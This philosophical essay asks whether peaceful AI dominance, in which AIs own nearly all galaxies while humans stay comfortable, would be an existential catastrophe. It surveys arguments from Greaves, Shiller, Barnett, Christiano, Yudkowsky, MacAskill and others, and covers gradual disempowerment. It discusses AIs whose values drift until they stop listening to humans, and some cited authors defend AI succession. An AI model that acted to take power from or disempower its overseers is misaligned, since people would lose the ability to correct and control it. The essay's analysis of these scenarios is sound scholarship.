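AIs that keep humans comfortable could do almost anything with the rest of the universe. The calculations above mostly gave no value to what they do there, but AIs might fill their galaxies with lives as good as any human has lived. Suppose again that humans have one galaxy and AIs have the other four billion. The AIs could use them in at least four ways:

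- Unconscious AIs make nothing of value. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it owns into paper clips.
- Conscious AIs flourish in ways humans would admire, with friendships, political arguments and music.
- Conscious AIs flourish in ways humans find alien. Their lives go well for them, but people can't see the appeal of anything they do.
- Unconscious AIs create happy beings of some other kind and look after them.

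People live equally well and own the same galaxy in all four futures. If only some of these futures are existential catastrophes, it must be because of what the AIs do elsewhere.

### How the definitions sort these futures

Greaves thinks that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, even by AIs, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, which gives a being's welfare the same weight whatever its species. In her view, human extinction would be a greater loss than the extinction of other species because humans have an unusual capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to settle space. AIs with both properties could matter for the same reasons.

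The AIs themselves might not need to feel anything. Greaves says in a footnote, which she credits to a discussion with Bales, that non-sentient AIs could take over and humans could die out without an existential catastrophe, as long as the AIs went on to create many beings with high welfare. Humans survive in the four futures above, so those should be easier to accept than the ones she discusses.

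The table shows which futures count as existential catastrophes under several definitions, assuming that value is proportional to resources and that humans would otherwise have kept the whole endowment and used it well.

| What has to be lost | Nothing of value | Admirable AI lives | Alien AI lives | Happy beings made by unconscious AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survival of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No | No |
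| Most of what *Homo sapiens* could have had | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development (Bostrom) | Yes | No | Depends on what is desirable | Probably not |
| The potential of humanity, including any new moral agents (Ord) | Yes | No | Depends on whether the AIs respond to moral reasons | Depends on whether the happy beings do |
| A large fraction of expected value, judged impartially (Greaves) | Yes | No | No, if the lives are good enough | No, if the lives are good enough |

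Ord's definition could, oddly, count a future full of happy beings as a catastrophe, because Ord cares about the ability to ask what would be best and then do it. Contented cows filling four billion galaxies might have a great deal of welfare, but they would lack that ability. A total utilitarian might still consider that future a great success.

Greaves's inequality also depends on who belongs to humanity, because it compares the loss with the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately. Suppose that humans were certain to stay in charge, that their future is worth 1 and an AI-run future 0.8, and that AIs already exist and would carry on without people. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, the loss from extinction is only 0.2. The loss from peaceful AI dominance is also 0.2, so AI dominance is as bad as extinction and counts as an existential catastrophe at any threshold.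 If "humanity" includes the AIs, the loss from extinction is 1, and the loss from AI dominance is only a fifth of that, far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves wants a broad reading of "humanity" and a benchmark that is enormously bad, so she would presumably compare the loss with 1.

If value is proportional to resources, the result depends mainly on a, the value that AIs get from a galaxy as a fraction of what humans would have got from it. Humans keep 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the endowment, so the loss is (1 − a) × (1 − 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), or almost exactly 1 − a. The loss reaches a 90% threshold only if a is below 0.1, and a 50% threshold only if a is below 0.5.

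| Value of AI use, a | Loss | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | Catastrophe at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 150% | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Nearly 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | 75% | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 40% | No | No |
| 1 | None | No | No |
| 2 | A gain of 100% | No | No |

The outcome in the bottom row would be an existential eucatastrophe. The top row describes AIs that do more harm than good. This could happen, for example, if AIs that didn't care about suffering built vast numbers of worker minds and found pain an efficient way to steer them.

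Someone who thinks a single flourishing galaxy already achieves nearly everything worth achieving can mostly ignore *a*, since humans have that galaxy anyway. For everyone else, it matters a great deal whether *a* is closer to 0 or 1.

### Replacing people with something better

The philosopher Derek Shiller (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them. One could accept peaceful AI dominance without going this far. Shiller doesn't want anybody forced or killed. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial children.

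Shiller begins with a claim that most people find easy to accept, that it would be wrong to keep warming the climate for a modest economic gain. It would be wrong even though the policy would also change who is born, so that the people who suffered from it would not have existed without it. People must therefore have some reason to avoid a worse future even when it makes no particular person worse off.

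He then argues that the same reason favours making the future better. When each choice brings different people into existence, the choice is between a happier population and a less happy one, and no fixed group is harmed or helped. If people may not pick the less happy population for a small gain, it is hard to see why they may pick it to avoid a small sacrifice. Shiller thinks artificial people would be the happier population, since their designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy, and they would also need no farmland.

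Some people object that hardship gives life depth. Shiller replies that designers could include exactly as much hardship as is good for a creature, and that humans are unlikely to have the right amount by chance. Others would rather cure humanity's faults than replace humanity. He expects that to be harder than starting from scratch, and adds that even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. If people want to keep humans for the sake of diversity, he is willing to keep a token number in small communities, which makes his proposal very close to peaceful AI dominance.

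The argument depends heavily on people being able to choose what artificial minds are like. It supports giving galaxies to AIs that somebody carefully designed to live well much more than it supports giving them to whichever AIs happen to have the money. Those AIs might have started out writing software or placing advertisements.

It also doesn't require AIs to be in charge. A human government convinced by Shiller could fill its own galaxies with happy artificial people. The number a therefore compares what AIs would choose to do with what humans would choose to do, not artificial lives with biological ones. Even if AIs lived far better than any human, a could still be below 1 if humans would have created even more such lives.

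Robin Hanson is relaxed about successors for a different reason. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants because human civilisation makes them, and he points out that biological descendants would also drift from present values. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such descendants could give people's lives more meaning. He appeals to a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue in the universe after everyone now alive has died. A composer may care whether anyone will listen to her music in a thousand years, and AIs with human-like tastes could listen to it. AIs whose lives humans find alien probably wouldn't, so Danaher's argument gives people less reason to create them.

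### What ordinary AIs would do with the galaxies

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett considers AIs that nobody designed as successors and that don't share human preferences because people failed to align them. He finds that the total view gives only weak reasons to expect less value from them.

One possible reason is that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious. Barnett doubts this because he thinks consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer could do as well as a brain.

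Strange goals don't worry him much either. A person's longing for a luxury watch seems no more worthy to him than an AI's wish to make a paper clip, but getting what they want could be good for both. On a preference-utilitarian view, making paper clips might be good for the AI even if it felt nothing. The paper-clip future would then have some value, though perhaps not much, since a single AI spread across four billion galaxies might count as only one individual with one satisfied preference.

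Another possible reason is that aligned AIs would share the human wish to create happy beings. Barnett replies that few humans have this wish strongly. Apart from their own children, most of the conscious creatures people create are animals raised for food. Many people would rather preserve a wilderness than build a data centre full of happy minds on it. He expects humans with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AIs would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones, and the difference in cost would be much the same whoever was in charge.

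The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about what AIs would want. In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), he suggests that people who trust AIs to live worthwhile lives are thinking of them as children, when it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising some strange counterpart of profit. In a reply to a reader, he added that there would be a negligible amount of good experience if it were only a side effect of AIs' goals, because nobody would be trying to produce it.

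This seems to me the most important point against Barnett, because a few people who do try to create good lives could produce more value than everyone else. Suppose that using all the galaxies for ordinary economic activity produces 1 unit of value as a by-product, and that a galaxy devoted to creating good lives produces 1,000 times as much value as one used for ordinary activity. If humans devoted only 1% of their galaxies to creating good lives, their future would be worth 0.99 + 10, or about 11. An AI-run future with no such altruists would be worth 1. That makes a about 0.09, so the outcome is an existential catastrophe even at a threshold of 90%.

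However, some AIs might be altruists too. If AIs devoted half of one per cent of their galaxies to good lives, their future would be worth about 6, a would be about 0.55, and the outcome would not be a catastrophe at either threshold. Barnett expects AIs to pick up moral concepts from the human writing they learn from, and thinks some could be more utilitarian than people are. The argument therefore depends on whether humans or AIs would include more altruists. Barnett's evidence that humans are mostly selfish doesn't settle this, because a small difference between the two small altruistic minorities could matter more than anything the majorities do.

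Christiano's estimates are compatible with almost any conclusion. His best guess was that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build aligned ones. The remaining 75% loss is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%. He said that more thought could move the 25% figure down to zero or above 90%.

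He also called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand over control to it than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must have an a of at least 0.9. AIs can fall well short of this without their rule being an existential catastrophe. At a = 0.6, humanity would have made a terrible bargain and lost 40% of the value of its future, but a 40% loss is below both thresholds.

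Christiano's example of an unaligned AI that might qualify is a simulated civilisation. People would simulate the evolution of life on something like the Earth until it produced a society slightly less mature than their own, then show its members the real world and put them in charge. Nobody would have trained these beings to want what humans want. One reader thought the example was cheating, because people would trust such a civilisation only if they expected its values to resemble theirs. But Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, for AIs that are trying to do what their operators want, so an AI can be unaligned in his sense and still have excellent values.

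*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* distinguishes whether a being deserves moral consideration from whether its flourishing is a desirable future, and argues that the two are related only in complicated ways. Animals deserve consideration because they can suffer, but few people would conclude that animals should inherit the galaxies. Similarly, even if Barnett is right that AIs matter morally and have rights, their civilisation might still make poor use of nearly all of the endowment.

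### Values that AIs might fail to inherit

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. Human values have many parts, and losing just one could make the future nearly worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly all of them but no dislike of repetition, which might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind, lacking only the part that cares about consciousness, might build a busy and ingenious civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

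This is a persuasive account of how a could be close to zero even for AIs that resemble humans in most respects. It is less persuasive as a claim about every departure from human values, since many of those values must be optional. A civilisation that didn't care for music or romantic love would be missing something, but it could still be full of friendship and discovery. People have also disagreed about values throughout history without regarding one another's lives as worthless.

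Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky expects misaligned AI to be disastrous, says in "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023) that he would consider it a win if strange artificial minds filled the universe and had fun in ways he could barely understand. But he expects a bleak universe with no fun of any kind. He argues that the wish for all sorts of beings to flourish is itself a human value, and that AIs won't have it unless somebody succeeds in giving it to them.

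Soares and Barnett would both be glad of happy aliens, but they disagree about whether AIs will turn out that way. Barnett is hopeful because he thinks AIs learn from human writing and so absorb human ideas of what matters. He grants that an AI could pick up human concepts without human preferences. This is a serious gap in his argument, because an AI could understand a value without holding it, as a con artist understands honesty.

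In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander describes an optimistic and a pessimistic future. In the first, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human ancestors fondly and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the second, a paper-clip maximiser kills everyone and never makes or wonders about anything that isn't useful for making paper clips. He expects something in between, which he could call "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

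The details he cares about include consciousness, which might accompany only a few of the useful ways to process information. He also wants the AIs to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and would like them to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Any AI that builds things will need physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI optimised for a single goal might have no use for it.

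One reader objected that only joy should matter, and that marking AIs down for having no art was like looking down on people who prefer genre novels. Another answered that joy is a measure of the good, not the good itself. In an alien future where AIs do nothing but sit in permanent bliss, a could be well above 1 for the first reader and might be close to zero for the second, even if they agreed about every fact.

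### Preferring one's own kind

Some people would still object to AI dominance if the AIs were conscious, happy and fond of philosophy. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

Alexander tests this preference by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams. He thinks people should resist if they can, and that it would be strange to call this speciesism, just as it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the aliens' plan violates rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace humans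 by force.

Peaceful AI dominance involves no force, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly, but we can change the story to fit. Suppose the aliens come to trade, and over several centuries they buy every star except the Sun at prices people are happy to accept. This violates nobody's rights, so someone who still wishes humans had kept the stars must have some other reason. A plain preference for humanity seems the most likely one.

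Erik Hoel's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* openly defends such a preference. Hoel takes it as an axiom that the future should be recognisably human, and thinks people are less able to judge whether a civilisation is good or bad the more it differs from humans as they are now. This would count heavily against the alien future. But AIs that fell in love and quarrelled about politics might be more recognisably human than our biological descendants after a million years of genetic engineering, so Hoel's principle could favour such AIs over some futures in which humans stay in charge.

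Barnett rejects this kind of partiality, which he calls "human species preservationism". He thinks it discriminates by species much as racists discriminate by race. In a 2024 post collected in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he says that preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary. Yet in the same post he defends his special concern for people alive today by saying that "morality is itself arbitrary" and that he chooses to value them. Someone who chooses to value humanity could give the same defence. Barnett might answer that living people have interests and a species does not, which is a better argument than the charge of arbitrariness.

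Suppose a person gives a good life in an AI civilisation a fraction w of the weight they give an equally good life in a human one. The loss is then 1 − wa. If the AIs use their galaxies exactly as well as humans would have (a = 1), the outcome is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 90% only if w is below 0.1, meaning that the person gives more than ten times as much weight to the life in the human civilisation.

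Many parents would count their own child's interests more than ten times as much as a stranger's. Such strong partiality is harder to justify towards people who will live in other galaxies a billion years from now. They are strangers too, and they may have less in common with anyone alive today than the first generations of AIs do. A person can reasonably be partial towards family, friends and perhaps present humanity without being partial towards all of humanity's descendants.

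An essay by Forethought suggests a compromise that suits this limited kind of partiality. Present human values would govern the surrounding region of space, and AIs would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. People would keep a recognisably human home, and nearly all of the endowment would be used as an impartial observer would want. Peaceful AI dominance that left humans one galaxy could divide space in the same way, but under the compromise the AIs would be pursuing what is good, and people would have agreed to the arrangement for that reason.

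### The dispute over AI succession

These arguments became more heated in 2025, when some of the people making them were also building the technology. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, published an essay arguing that all jobs will inevitably be automated and that people should speed this up. Jan Kulveit, who studies how humans might gradually lose power to AI, called the essay an example of clever people doing evil things while their minds supply reasons why they are heroes.

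His more substantive complaint was that the essay ignores the possibility of choosing. Humanity isn't very well coordinated now, but he thinks it could be. He also noted that the essay says little about what humans would do in a fully automated economy. He suspected that at least one of its authors thinks AIs matter morally simply because they have goals, whether or not they are conscious, and so sees little wrong with AIs replacing people. In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), Kulveit argues more generally that such views spread because it is painful to believe that AI could end humanity while helping to build it, and the idea that replacement is noble or inevitable relieves that pain.

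He cited a comment from about two years earlier as evidence that Barnett's views had changed. In it, Barnett described humans handing power to AIs, whose values then drifted until they stopped listening to humans. Barnett called this "very bad" and thought people might prevent it by using AIs to predict it. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than the comment suggested. He said he had objected mainly to violent disempowerment and should have made that clear. Another participant said the authors had held similar views before they founded the company.

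Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the belief is false. Coal mine owners have a motive to doubt climate science, and the way to answer them is still with climate science. The explanation does give outsiders a reason to check the argument more carefully than usual, especially where it depends on guesses that nobody can yet test. The same caution applies to those who find AI succession repugnant because, as Shiller points out, attachment to one's own group has often misled people.

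Someone who thinks succession is inevitable can also deny that it is an existential catastrophe without showing that AI lives are valuable, because an outcome that was already certain doesn't reduce the expected value of the future. But the outcome could still be dreadful, and people would be right to regret it.

### When nobody can tell whether the AIs are conscious

Even if AIs composed symphonies and held elections, others might not be able to tell whether they felt anything. Alexander notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that present AIs have nothing like them. Octopuses are only limited evidence that AIs would be conscious, because octopuses, like humans, are animals with bodies to protect, and AIs may reach intelligence by a very different route.

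Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AIs are conscious and use their galaxies exactly as well as humans would have, and a 60% chance that they feel nothing and all of it is worthless. The expected loss is then 60%, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. Someone would have to be more than 90% sure that the AIs feel nothing for the expected loss to pass the higher threshold.

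Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the actual value an event destroys rather than by expected value. On that definition, the AIs' use of the galaxies is either no loss or a nearly total one, and humans might never learn which.

This uncertainty is a good reason to put off the decision. Humans who kept control could study consciousness for as long as they needed and give galaxies to AIs later if the findings were encouraging, but they could not take back galaxies they had already given away. Christiano is interested in good successors but still thinks it better to build aligned AI.

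But a reason to wait doesn't show that the outcome would be a catastrophe. Someone who defines existential catastrophe as lost potential, and thinks AIs' potential counts, can't call peaceful AI dominance a catastrophe just because humans end up with one galaxy in four billion. If value is proportional to resources and humans would otherwise have been certain to keep the endowment, the outcome is a catastrophe by both of Greaves's thresholds if AIs would use the endowment less than a tenth as well as humans, and by neither if they would use it at least half as well.

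## Humans who keep control and use the endowment badly

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that humans would use the endowment well if they kept it, but they might not. Suppose that humans stay in charge permanently and no AI has power over anyone. They own all four billion galaxies and live as comfortably as in the other cases, but achieve only a small part of what was possible. If this future is an existential catastrophe, losing control to AIs is only one of several ways to cause one. If it isn't, people who call AI rule a catastrophe because it wastes the galaxies need to explain why the same waste by humans is not one.

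"Better Futures", a 2025 essay series from Forethought, argues that humans could waste most of their future without noticing. Its authors include Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill.

### How a pleasant future can fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill score futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it is worth at least 0.9.

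They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could still fall far short of the best possible future, though most people would probably consider it close to the best.

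Humans might choose the wrong population size. On the total view, filling a galaxy with flourishing lives would be enormously valuable, but it wouldn't make anyone already alive better off, so a contented society might never think of doing it. People could own four billion galaxies and keep nearly all of them as nature reserves. A total utilitarian would consider that an almost complete waste, though some environmentalists would call it the only good use of space.

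People might also treat digital minds badly. If they owned such minds as they own software today, most of the beings in the universe could have much worse lives than they might have had, even if none of them suffered. But if people tried to be fair by giving digital minds full rights, those minds could multiply quickly, become the majority of voters and take over most decisions. On a view that gives special importance to human values, this peaceful AI dominance would lose almost everything of value.

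Humans might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Today, better health usually gives people more pleasure, more of what they want and more chance of friendship and knowledge, so it hardly matters which of these is the real goal. A civilisation that can design minds would have to choose, for example between beings that feel constant bliss but know nothing and beings with friends and knowledge. If it chose wrongly, it could waste most of its resources.

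History gives some reason to think that people could make such mistakes without realising it. Most societies since the invention of farming have had slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today, people raise tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that there are many mistakes to make and that wealth doesn't prevent them, but they don't claim to know which ones future people will make.

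### Value as a product of several factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future because a future's value may be the product of several factors. These might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. A future that scores 0.8 on all five is worth about 0.33.

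The toy model uses independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034. Only one future in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the value of the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17. About 13% of futures would have at least half the value of the best, which is still a minority but a much larger one than if the factors were independent.

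Multiplying is also more convincing for some factors than for others. If nobody is conscious, there can be no happiness, so a zero for consciousness plausibly removes most of the value. It is less obvious that a galaxy of happy, free people would be worth a tenth as much if they were all fairly similar.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares the value humanity could lose through a catastrophe with the value it could lose even if it avoids one. He uses "Surviving" for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future worth roughly nothing, and "Flourishing" for how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

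Suppose, as he does, that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

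The factor of 36 depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range of reasonable estimates. If Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, the second problem is 1.9 times as large as the first, but if they are 99% and 1%, it is 9,801 times as large. The figure for Flourishing is mostly a matter of judgement. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill once put it below 1%, then near 10%, and later at 5% to 10%.

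*The Basic Case* also argues that rescuing humanity is worth less than it seems, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run. Suppose well-run and badly run worlds are equally likely. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average.

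### Objections to such a demanding standard

Many people would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain than a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, anyone who thinks the certain utopia is better must score it above 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this makes their own view hard to believe at first.

Their reply is partly psychological. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and notice what else is missing. A society that reached the common-sense utopia might similarly see how much better it could do. This explains how people could overrate the utopia, but it doesn't prove that they do. Some people may also refuse the gamble because extinction would kill everyone they know, a reason separate from how good the future would be.

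Someone could instead defend the utopia by saying that value levels off, so that one happy solar system already achieves most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that the defender must still decide how to count suffering. If good and bad things level off separately and in the same way, one solar system's worth of suffering anywhere in the universe is as bad as the whole utopia is good. A civilisation spread across billions of galaxies would then have to be almost perfectly free of suffering to be mostly great.

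The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before value levels off. But then a million galaxies of suffering and a million equally happy ones cancel out, and adding a single utopian solar system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. This is a strong reply to people who would be content with one star, because they can keep their view only by accepting one of two strange ways of counting suffering.

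Scoring a future at a tiny fraction of the best can also make it sound bleak. Moorhouse himself says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that it would be a mistake to think of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren or hollow. Even today's world with its pain and cruelty removed might score that low. People in a human-run future worth 10% of the best could therefore have every reason to be glad they were born.

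MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to working on Flourishing is that people may be able to do very little about it. A company or charity can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, but rules about digital minds or the ownership of space probably need governments to agree. Superintelligent advisers might also do the work better later. Forethought replies that some important decisions will come early, and that the work could still be worthwhile even if its expected value were cut by 90%. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that the case for the work ultimately depends on whether there are good concrete things to do. If there aren't, people have less reason to work on the problem, even though the loss is just as large.

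### How the yardstick decides the verdict

Suppose human rule has a 4% chance of leading to the best feasible future and a 96% chance of leading to a comfortable but wasteful one worth 6.25% as much. Human rule is then worth 10% of the best feasible future on average. Suppose also that AI rule would reliably be worth 8%, and that humans would certainly have stayed in charge if AI had not taken over.

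| Yardstick | Under human rule | Under AI rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100% | 8% | Loss of 92% |
| Expected value | 10% | 8% | Loss of 20% |
| Most likely future | 6.25% | 8% | Gain of 28% |

AI dominance is an existential catastrophe when measured by the best future still possible, even if a catastrophe requires losing 90% of the value, but not when measured by expected value, even if the threshold is 50%. The results differ because the best future had only a 4% chance of happening. The first measure treats that future as certain, while expected value weights it by its probability. AI rule is also better than what humans would most probably have done.

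Now suppose humans stay in charge but commit irreversibly to the wasteful future. The value of the best future still possible falls from 100% to 6.25%, and expected value falls from 10% to 6.25%, a loss of 37.5%. Both losses are larger than those from AI dominance. So anyone who condemns AI dominance purely for the value it destroys should condemn this human decision at least as strongly.

Someone could object to the word "catastrophe" here because humans might never make such a decision. Greaves points out that it is natural to call founding a space settlement an event, but less natural to call never founding one an event. Similarly, a constitution that banned all further moral reform could be an existential catastrophe, while a civilisation that never got round to reform might not have suffered one, even though it could be just as wasteful.

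With a threshold of 50%, AI rule is a catastrophe by expected value only if it is worth less than half as much as human rule. If human rule were worth 50% on average, AI rule worth 8% would be a catastrophe. If human rule is worth 5% to 10%, as MacAskill estimates, the cutoff for AI rule falls to between 2.5% and 5%.

MacAskill lists both extinction and permanent disempowerment as failures to survive. But *The Basic Case* counts a future as such a failure only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future under AI rule worth 8% is far above that cutoff, so it counts as survival by this definition, even though humans have permanently lost control.

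This changes MacAskill's arithmetic. Suppose there is an 80% chance of human rule, worth 10%, and a 20% chance of AI rule. If AI rule were worth 8% instead of nothing, preventing it would add only 0.4 percentage points to expected value instead of 2. Improving human rule from 10% to 10.5% would add just as much.

### Whether humans would correct their mistakes

Humans can reflect on their values and change course. This is a better reason to doubt that human and AI rule are equally valuable than to prefer human rule when they seem equal. If both are worth 10% on average, the human figure should already include the chance that humans improve, so citing that chance again would count it twice.

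Some evidence supports optimism. Many societies have abolished slavery and given women legal rights. *Convergence and Compromise* also notes that people can achieve things that are very unlikely to happen by chance if they aim for them. For example, hardly any arrangement of metal will fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them.

But much past progress came from people campaigning against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't do this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Forethought also doubts that people would agree after more reflection, since small differences in their views could grow. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

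Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and think of arguments no human would, but people might ignore them. *The case for trying to make good futures better* points out that nobody held a moral consultation before building the first factory farm, and doubts that the world would listen if an AI said eating meat was terrible. AIs in charge could also reflect, and might do it better than humans. So the ability to correct mistakes favours human rule only if humans would be more willing than AIs to use it, or would start from better values.

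MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that keeps many futures open, lets different moral views flourish and makes its major decisions thoughtfully. Humans who keep control may or may not build such a society. If they live comfortably but stop questioning their values, they would lose most of the advantage that reflection was supposed to provide.

### Whether humanity has a claim to the galaxies

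People might also object to AI dominance on the grounds that the galaxies were humanity's to settle. This is an argument about rights, so it doesn't require humans to use the galaxies well. Someone who inherits a house may leave it empty, and a stranger who would make better use of it still has no right to take it. If humanity has a similar claim to the galaxies, AIs that took them would wrong humans even if the AIs used them better.

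It is hard to say what would give humans such a claim to the galaxies. Nobody made them, and humans have done no work on them. Being able to reach them first is a weak basis for a claim, especially when others might get there later. *The Basic Case* gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss two ways of dividing space, and both have problems. If the first to arrive could keep what they found, a few people or companies with the fastest ships might own nearly everything. If everyone alive got an equal share, many shares would go to people who had no use for them or would do harm with them. An equal division would also require deciding whether AIs count as people. If AIs have moral status and exist when space is divided, their claim to unowned stars might be as good as anyone's.

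The claim is most persuasive when it concerns future generations. Suppose the people alive in one century sell every galaxy to AIs at a fair price. Their descendants might reasonably feel that their ancestors sold something that wasn't theirs alone. A defender of the sale could reply that each generation uses up or sells things its descendants might have wanted, and usually owes them a fair inheritance rather than any particular object. Proceeds that gave every descendant a long and excellent life might be enough. But they wouldn't satisfy descendants who wanted to build civilisations of their own, since there would be no other galaxies to buy.

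### Rule by a few people

Humanity's claim to the galaxies does not determine which humans would control them. Even if one human dictator makes all the decisions, humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense. By Pettit's standard of freedom, the comfortable subjects of a human dictator are no freer than those of an AI.

Advanced AI could make such rule much easier to maintain. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who had aims of their own and could refuse orders. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AIs could do all the work an institution needs to survive, and that a dominant institution could pursue the same values for millions of years.

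The best reply is that a human ruler would at least start with human sympathies, and would have unlimited time and excellent advice. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers expected a dictator in good conditions to work out what is valuable and pursue it. Forethought doubts that reflection would reliably lead people to the right values. It thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade between groups that want different things. For example, people who care mainly about their home planet could give up distant galaxies to people who want to fill them with good lives, but a single ruler with the wrong values would have nobody to trade with.

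An average can therefore hide how much human futures differ. Suppose there is a 60% chance that many people share power, in a future worth 15%, and a 40% chance that a small group rules, in a future worth 2.5%. Human rule is again worth 10% on average. AI rule worth 8% would be much better than rule by the small group, but 47% worse than shared human rule.

How people prevent AI dominance could change these odds. Nielsen (2026) warns in *Which Future?* that focusing too much on losing control of AI can concentrate power in other ways, and calls reliance on trusted authorities "a single point of failure". Suppose that governments kept AIs out of power by giving a few officials control over all advanced computing, and that this raised the chance of rule by a small group from 40% to 60%. Human rule would then be worth 7.5% on average, less than the AI rule that the controls were meant to prevent.

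## Comfort that depends on AIs continuing to provide it

In the cases so far, we have assumed that people stay comfortable. But people who own and decide almost nothing can't make anyone look after them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AIs could take over most of what people do for society without any AI plotting against anyone, and that people might then lose their comfort as well as their influence.

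### Why institutions look after people

Markets, governments and cultures have a mixed record, but they give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this happens for two reasons. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

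Wages are much of the reason the economy provides for people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she has money because somebody pays for her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AIs did the work more cheaply, most of that income would stop going to workers. They would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those workers need.

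Companies would be under pressure to replace people with AIs, because rivals that didn't wait for human approval could decide faster. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which don't apply to software. Young people who expected AIs to take over a profession would have less reason to train for it, which would speed up the change.

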